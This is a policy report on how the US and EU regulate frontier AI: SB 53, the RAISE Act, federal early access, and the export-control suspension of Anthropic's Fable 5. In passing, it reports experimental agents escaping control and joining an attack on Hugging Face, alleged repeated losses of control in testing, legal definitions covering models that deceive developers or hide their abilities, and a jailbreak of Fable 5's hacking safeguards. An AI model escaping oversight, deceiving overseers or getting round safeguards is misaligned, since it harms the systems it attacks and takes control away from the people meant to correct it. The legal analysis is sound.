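It is less clear how the FDA will handle software that can hold a conversation or write a diagnosis. In a discussion paper that August, the FDA (2026) asked how it should test and monitor devices that use generative AI, and it received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reported that some lawyers doubt the agency has authority over a device that can do a doctor's job.

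### Europe's rules for ordinary software

American law requires no such review for a spreadsheet or a video game. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security standards for almost any software or connected device sold in the EU. It exempts products that have their own rules, such as cars and medical devices, and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

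The first major duty took effect on September 11, 2026. A company that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send more detail within 72 hours, and file a final report within 14 days of having a fix. From December 11, 2027, companies must also design products securely, sell them without known exploitable flaws, and supply security updates, generally for at least five years. Companies can assess most products themselves, but some, such as firewalls, need an outside assessment. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

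The EU's new Product Liability Directive governs claims after software hurts someone. It covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The directive makes clear that software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, is a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. If the technology makes that proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows it is likely. Companies can also be liable for failing to supply security updates.

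People can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for purely financial losses. US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, and they are now considering the question in lawsuits over chatbots.

### The fight over encryption

American lawmakers who want to license software have to deal with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining how it worked. At the time, the government classed strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes, so the State Department told him he needed a license. Posting code online counted as exporting it, because foreigners could download it.

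Bernstein sued in 1995. He argued that programmers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas to each other, so requiring a license to publish it was a prior restraint. Courts rarely allow prior restraints, which are rules that stop speech before it happens. A district judge agreed with him. In May 1999 a federal appeals court upheld the ruling in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* by two votes to one, partly because the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and set no firm deadline for their decisions.

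The appeals court later withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing could take place, the government changed the rules to let people publish encryption source code online without a license, as long as they notified officials. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the question, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. In practice, programmers still won, and strong encryption is now standard in web browsers and phones.

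Other courts accepted that code can be speech but let governments regulate what it does. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code but said judges should consider the code's function. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a third upheld an order against a magazine that had posted a program that broke DVD copy protection. The judges treated the program as speech but thought the order targeted its ability to unlock discs, not any idea it expressed.

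### Could free speech protect an AI model?

Mark and Scher, who favor restrictions on dangerous models, expect courts to treat different parts of a model differently. Courts would probably protect training algorithms as speech, because engineers write them in readable code and discuss them with each other. It is harder to argue that weights are speech, since nobody communicates by reading trillions of numbers. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the machine-readable version of a program, and say the *Bernstein* court refused to protect it. That overstates the opinion, because the judges expressly left the question open. But the comparison is reasonable, and weights look more like instructions to a machine than a message to a person.

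Text that a model produces is more likely to get protection as speech. Users can express themselves through it, and the Supreme Court has recognized a right to receive speech. Opponents of an approval rule could argue that a language model's whole function is to produce expression, so controlling its release controls speech. Mandatory safety tests might also push companies to train models to avoid lawful subjects.

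Mark and Scher think an approval rule could survive even if judges accept much of this. Courts have allowed licensing systems that affect speech if they have four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, a right to go to court, and a requirement that the government justify a refusal. Courts would apply a fairly lenient test to a rule aimed at what a model can do, such as copying itself or breaking into computers, and a much stricter one to a rule aimed at particular text, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. Even under the stricter test, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) would help the government, because the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups to resolve disputes peacefully without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

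Secrecy rules for AI research would be harder to defend, because the government would be stopping publication outright. It would have to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine from printing what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information.

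No court has yet ruled on an approval requirement for AI models. If the four safeguards apply, the government would have to justify keeping a model off the market, which could make such a rule quite different from drug approval. Tegmark wants the company to bear the burden of proof, as drugmakers do. Congress would have a better chance of putting the burden there with a rule about a model's dangerous abilities than with one about what the model may write.

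## What must a developer do to release a frontier model in the United States?

A company can train and release a frontier model in the United States without anyone's permission. Since January 1, 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, report on each new model, and tell the state about certain serious accidents. The federal government asks for early access to new models, but a developer can say no.

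OpenAI is a good example because its products and accidents have tested several of these rules. The compulsory duties in this table come from SB 53, a California law.

| Stage | Compulsory | Voluntary | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Telling the government about a planned training run | Permission to start |
| Internal use | Send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Showing the public those summaries | Permission, inspection |
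| Launch | Publish a report on the model by the release date | Giving federal agencies up to 30 days' early access | Approval, compulsory government tests |
| After launch | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Reporting lesser incidents | Routine inspection |

### Who has to comply

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, the bill Bengio had defended. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes any later training the company adds to the original run. A data center with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their rated speed, would take about a month to reach the threshold.

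Most of the duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that crosses the computing threshold of 10^26 operations must still publish basic facts about its model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company whose models all stay below that threshold has none of these duties, whatever its revenue.

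Training compute is a rough guide to danger, since better methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations. The legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller developers' models may also pose catastrophic risks in the future. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

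### Before and during training

OpenAI doesn't have to tell any American regulator that it is starting a training run, though it had to for about 15 months. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies training models with more than 10^26 operations tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. The order didn't require them to get approval. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making these reports quarterly, but it never finished the rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025.

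Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then adds, how it uses outside assessors, and how it keeps unreleased weights from being stolen.

The framework deals with catastrophic risk, which has a narrow definition. The developer's model must be capable of contributing materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must also do one of these things:

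- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes falls in share prices and information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. It also does not cover slower or more scattered harms, such as biased hiring or a chatbot's effect on one vulnerable teenager.

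California sets no minimum standard for the safeguards. The company decides what level of ability is too dangerous and what to do about it, and SB 53 requires the company to follow the framework it publishes. The company must review the framework every year and may change it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 1047 would have gone further. Before training a model, developers would have needed safety protocols and a way to shut the model down completely, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The bill would also have required annual independent audits. Critics said the shutdown rule was technically infeasible and would make it hard to publish open models.

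### Using the model inside the company

OpenAI's staff can use a working model as soon as training produces it. SB 53's reporting duties at launch apply when a company "deploys" a model, which means making it available to someone outside the company other than testers.

Large developers' one duty at this stage is to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they notify the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. The public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request, and the office must restrict them to staff who need to see them. The law gives the office no power to stop a developer from using the model.

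Employees may be the people most likely to reveal a problem. SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or their managers about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for warnings and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

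But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer who works on model speed and notices something alarming would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report violations, but it may not help someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule.

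### Launch day

OpenAI must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially changed model. Every frontier developer must give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and a way to contact it. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that leading developers already published with most new models. It may remove trade secrets and security details if it explains what kind of information it removed and keeps the full version for five years.

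Nobody at the state has to read the report before the launch. A drugmaker, by contrast, has to wait for the FDA's decision.

Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to post a high-level summary of the data they used to train their models. It does not specify how detailed the summary must be, and when LawAI examined the law, the attorney general had not issued guidance or started enforcing it. xAI is challenging the law in court, arguing that its choice of data is a trade secret.

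#### A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a developer had violated SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and said it was the company's first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

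OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous.

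The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI broke a promise it had written itself, and it could lawfully have written a weaker one beforehand. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, made a similar point when he called the law's floor very low. Still, without SB 53, OpenAI could have ignored its own framework with less legal risk.

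### After an accident

A developer that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Drug companies have the same 15 days, but their duty can begin with a single sick patient. SB 53 counts only four kinds of incident:

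1. Someone gets at the model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk, as defined above, actually causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Behavior in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

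Hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned what was happening only when Hugging Face told it, days later. These details come from the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The first three categories would not cover even a serious break-in at a software company if it injured no one and cost less than $1 billion. The fourth is closer, but it requires deception aimed at the developer, and OpenAI's agents could have escaped through a technical flaw without deceiving anyone. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should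 have signed the earlier one.

California investigated anyway, and at the end of September Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. His office said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

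On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI objected that the suit "appears to single out" one company over a problem every major lab has found (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The court has not decided whether OpenAI broke any law.

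No company is publicly known to have been penalized under SB 53. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is less than a quarter of the fee for a full new drug application, and at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. A company could face several penalties at once, and the bad publicity might cost it more. But a developer racing its rivals would probably not delay a launch over a fine of that size. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

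### Who checks?

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law for lacking a systematic way to verify compliance. ARI, an advocacy group that favors stronger AI rules, expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute supports this, because the accusation came from a private group reading public documents. A health inspector can enter a sandwich shop's kitchen, but SB 53 gives no official the right to enter an AI company and test a model.

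SB 53's defenders say it is meant to produce evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. On this view, companies should manage risks in their own way and disclose how, while governments check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for such a fast-changing technology.

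This is a good argument for disclosure, but the Hugging Face attack shows a weakness in California's rules, because legislators can't learn from accidents that companies don't have to report. Ziosi also says California needs to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure it hears enough about serious incidents. The public will get its first official information in 2027, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). From January 1 of that year, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized annual summaries of critical incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports.

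### New York and Illinois

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher than California's SB 53. It would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it to be more like SB 53.

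New York's amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. It no longer bans risky releases, and the maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

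Illinois has also enacted a frontier law focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI. None of the three states requires approval before release. Because frontier developers sell to the whole country, a rule in one large state tends to affect every American customer. OpenAI, for example, does not publish a separate system card for Californians.

### Early access for the federal government

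Federal testing is voluntary. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examines models under agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two agreements in August 2024, when the center was called the US AI Safety Institute. They agreed to give its researchers access to major new models before and after release.

These tests can be useful. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that was already on the market and that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined the flaws with another trick to take control of the computer the agent was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

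On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order to expand this kind of early access. New models had become very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and the administration wanted to protect important computer systems before hackers could use the same models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* describes a process that works roughly like this:

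1. National security agencies develop classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government to assess a model it is working on.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before release.
4. The government may extend that access to "trusted partners" it chooses, to help protect critical infrastructure.
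5. The developer decides when to release the model.

The order does not require a license or a safety test, and it gives the government no power to block a release. The FDA, by contrast, can stop a drug trial during its own 30-day review.

On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the framework for these reviews but gave no details about its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Because the government has not published the framework, outsiders cannot judge how demanding the tests are or what counts as failing one. By early October companies had also begun adopting a self-regulatory safety framework laid out by Trump, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and other developers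 at about the same time.

#### Saying no

A developer that declines to provide early access breaks no law and can still release its model on schedule. The June order relies on incentives. For example, companies may want help finding dangerous flaws, and many hope to sell to the government.

Refusing might still hurt a developer in practice. WilmerHale warns that the voluntary terms could later appear in government contracts and in cybersecurity guidance for particular industries. The administration also has legal powers that don't require a company's cooperation, such as the export controls it used on two Anthropic models that same June. A developer could reasonably worry about annoying the officials who hold those powers, even though the June order contains no such threat. Early access may therefore be less voluntary than it sounds, but it is not approval before release. The government can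 suggest that a model wait, and the company may agree for its own reasons, without anyone having to publish a decision or meet a legal standard.

### Washington against the states

The Trump administration has spent more effort on limiting state AI laws than on writing federal ones. Companies complain that fifty sets of rules would be hard to follow. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. An attempt to put similar language in the annual defense bill failed later that year.

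Trump then issued an order on December 11, 2025. It told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considers onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026. In March the administration published recommendations for Congress on a single national approach.

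Federal law can override, or preempt, state law, but a president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order. A court must find that the statute conflicts with the Constitution or federal law, or Congress must pass a law that displaces it. The task force had not stopped SB 53 by July, when the National Law Review advised companies to check whether the law applied to them and to prepare for the 2027 deadlines.

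SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services recognize a future federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's, and companies can then follow the federal rule instead. The act also stops California's cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

The main question in the preemption dispute is what would replace the state laws. A national rule with real testing could be simpler for companies and safer for the public. But if Congress overrides the states and replaces their laws with little, it will remove the only binding American rules written specifically for frontier models. ARI quotes Newsom himself saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough," and worries about a middle outcome in which Congress copies this weak law and makes it the national maximum.

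### Bills that are not law

Senate negotiators have discussed the strongest federal proposal, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report from September. Their draft would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The draft would override state AI laws.

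Three senators were leading the talks: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had published no text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

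A power to block releases would resemble drug approval if every developer needed clearance. It would be closer to the drug law of 1938, with its automatic approvals, if companies could release models unless the government objected. The reported terms suggest the second arrangement, since the government would act only against "certain models", but the draft could change.

The Great American AI Act would set up a federal framework and, for three years, override state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. It is a bipartisan discussion draft, and nobody has formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). If it passed as written, it could suspend much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, though probably not general laws like those Bonta is using against OpenAI.

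The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still an outline, are not law either. Barmann noted in November that a comprehensive AI bill had stalled in Congress even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and supporters of any bill that has not passed by then will have to introduce it again.

California may move first. On December 7, the opening day of its new session, legislators introduced several bills that would go well beyond SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a blog post that supports two of them, describes three:

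- AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would strengthen SB 53. The speaker of the Assembly is a co-author, which improves its chances.
- SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, would limit how much of its computing power a company could devote to AI research and development. It would also set minimum spending on safety and security, and make companies wait before using a new model to help develop the next one. The state could eventually limit how fast models improve.
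- SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium.

SB 27 would regulate what companies do with a model before any customer sees it, which is when OpenAI's agents escaped. This would be a much bigger change than a release rule, because a developer could violate SB 27 without selling the model. The Great American AI Act's ban on state rules for model development could block SB 27.

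## Can the US government pull a model from the market?

No US law sets out a procedure for taking an AI model off the market. But the Commerce Department did so in June 2026 by sending Anthropic an export-control letter, and most of the company's customers lost access to its newest models for almost three weeks. Earlier that year, the Pentagon used a law against sabotage to bar Anthropic from military work. Courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon acted lawfully, and no court has ruled on the Commerce letter.

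### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model but have different safeguards, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards were meant to stop everyday programmers from using it to hack infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to find and fix weaknesses in important software.

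Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking, and the government learned of it. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees in the United States.

The letter left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it turned the models off for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was being made to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

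On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The list of approved organizations had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Fable 5 stayed unavailable until July 1, the day after Commerce withdrew the license requirement for both models.

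### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, gave the government's side. He said a "highly credible" partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that people could get past Fable 5's safeguards and obtain something that worked as a cyber weapon. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, but by his account Anthropic refused and "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both his account and Anthropic's, which is very different.

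The letter gave no details of the government's concern, and at first officials offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. The company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own AI testing center, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

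Both sides had an interest in having their own account believed, but Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little to gain from a false alarm. Officials could reasonably have worried that people who found one way around the safeguards would find others and reach the much more dangerous model they protected, which could justify a short pause. But if Anthropic's tests are right, the order did little to keep the reported abilities from foreign hackers, who could have used Kimi K2.7 instead. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models for two weeks, when some of them might otherwise have been helping to fix the problem.

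### The two provisions Lutnick cited

The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the 2018 export control act. It lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, including by telling one person that a license is now required. A model that is exceptionally good at hacking could plausibly qualify. But the provision applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include a chance for public comment.

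In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. He was referring to is-informed letters in general, which do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. His answer is awkward for a letter that relies on section 4817. Commerce could reply that it asked for public comments in 2018 on AI as a possible emerging technology, but asking for comments does not amount to deciding that AI is one.

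The second provision, 15 CFR 744.22(b), is narrower. It lets BIS require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of helping military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern. But it calls the letter's worldwide scope unprecedented because the letter covered every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

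Commerce could argue that a Russian agent can easily pose as a Canadian customer. That is a fair reason to demand better identity checks, and perhaps a broad ban while the company builds them. But Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

These rules apply to a technology, even a dangerous one, only if someone exports or transfers it. When a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, only text passes between the customer and Anthropic's servers, and the model's weights stay on those servers.

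In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS concluded that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives none of the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it had none. The rule on renting chips that BIS issued in November also fits those opinions, since it requires licenses for shipping the chips and does not treat their remote use as an export.

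A comparison with ordinary software also favors Anthropic. Under the EAR, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable object code is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from it to the source code. Someone using Fable 5 gets less than that, because they receive no copy of the program in any form.

Commerce's best reply is that access can transfer some of a model's abilities through distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign labs such as DeepSeek do this. Harvard Law Review answers that, according to BIS, "theoretical or potential access" to a technology is not a release. This is convincing for ordinary customers. Distillation takes a great many queries, so it might justify limits on bulk use, but it is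 a weak reason to stop a Canadian lawyer from asking for help with a brief.

Rozenshtein raises another possibility, that a model's answer might itself be an export if it gave a foreign user working instructions for a controlled hacking tool. The EAR's definition of "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This argument doesn't require the weights to move, but it applies only to particular answers, and the letter covered everything the models could do.

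Commerce had the strongest case for foreign engineers at Anthropic who work directly with the weights. The weights are the technology itself, so giving someone access to them is probably a release.

The EAR also exempts published software, and according to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have used this exemption because so many people had access to its models. This argument looks weaker than the others, since Anthropic sold the use of its models but kept the weights secret. The exemption would do more for a developer that posts its weights for anyone to download. An export-control letter is therefore least useful against open-weight releases, which can't be undone.

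### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the 2018 act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the judge never decided whether the order was legal. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

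Commerce has not given up this power. At the July hearing, Kessler warned that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers don't follow the voluntary early-access process in Trump's June 2 order, S&P Global reported.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

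### How a drug or an aircraft comes off the market

The FDA cannot order a recall of most prescription drugs. It asks the company to recall the drug, and companies usually agree. If one refuses, the agency can go to court to have the drug seized, or it can begin withdrawing the drug's approval, which normally means offering the company a hearing first. The health secretary can suspend an approval immediately if a drug is an "imminent hazard" and hold the hearing afterwards, but has done so only once, in 1977, for the diabetes drug phenformin.

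The FAA can move faster. It grounded the 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, citing satellite data and evidence from the crash site that suggested a link with the earlier Lion Air accident. In August 2020 it proposed mandatory changes to the aircraft and asked for comments. It let the aircraft fly again that November.

| | Withdrawing a drug's approval | Grounding an aircraft | The June letter |
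|---|---|---|---|
| Published test | New evidence that the drug is unsafe or does not work, among other grounds | An unsafe condition likely to exist in other aircraft of the same type | An unacceptable risk of helping military intelligence in certain countries |
| Technical findings | The FDA sets out its evidence | The FAA describes the defect and the fix | The letter did not describe the problem |
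| Appeal | A hearing, then a federal court | A federal court | No hearing beforehand, and limited review in court |
| Same fault in a rival's product | The same test applies | The same test applies | No public rule for comparable models |

The right to appeal was especially weak. BIS's rules generally let a company ask the under secretary to reconsider a decision, but here the under secretary's boss had signed the letter. The 2018 act also exempts export-control decisions from the main statute used to challenge federal agencies in court, so a company would have to argue that Commerce had violated the Constitution or gone clearly beyond its powers.

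Acting without warning was not in itself unusual, since the FDA and the FAA can both do it in an emergency. A slower procedure also has drawbacks. The FDA proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, in October 2020 after a large trial found no benefit, but it stayed on sale until April 2023.

More seriously, Anthropic had no published standard to meet before it could sell Fable 5 again, so it had to negotiate. Axios reported at the end of June that it was still unclear how the company had dealt with the government's concerns. Boeing, by contrast, knew what it had to change on the MAX, and so did its competitors and passengers.

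#### Did the government single out Anthropic?

A regulator can reasonably act against one company if only that company's product has the fault. The FAA had no reason to ground Airbus jets, which did not use MCAS. But Anthropic's tests suggested that competing models could do the same things that had alarmed officials, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict those models in the same way. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order.

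There is some evidence on the other side, since officials were also slowing down at least one of Anthropic's rivals, though by request and not by order. According to Mayer Brown, another developer said on June 26 that it was releasing its new models only to a small group of trusted partners at first, at the government's request. Axios reported that OpenAI had also gone through government reviews that the company called unsustainable.

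#### A recall that depended on nationality

When the FAA grounds an aircraft, Americans cannot fly on it. Lutnick's letter cut Americans off from Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them from foreigners. If Anthropic had checked every customer's passport, it could have kept selling the model to Americans, including criminals. If AI companies get better at verifying nationality, Commerce will find it harder to use export law to take a model away from everyone.

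### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

By June the government had already tried another way to cut Anthropic off. The Pentagon had been using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through contractors. In late 2025 it asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those as well. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply the models without restrictions.

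Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Formal notice of the designation came a few days later. The Pentagon relied on two similar laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

#### California

The first law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems because of the risk that an adversary will sabotage those systems. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the designation under this law in March and ruled against the government in August. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing them, denied it a fair process and gone beyond the statute. Nothing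 in the law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

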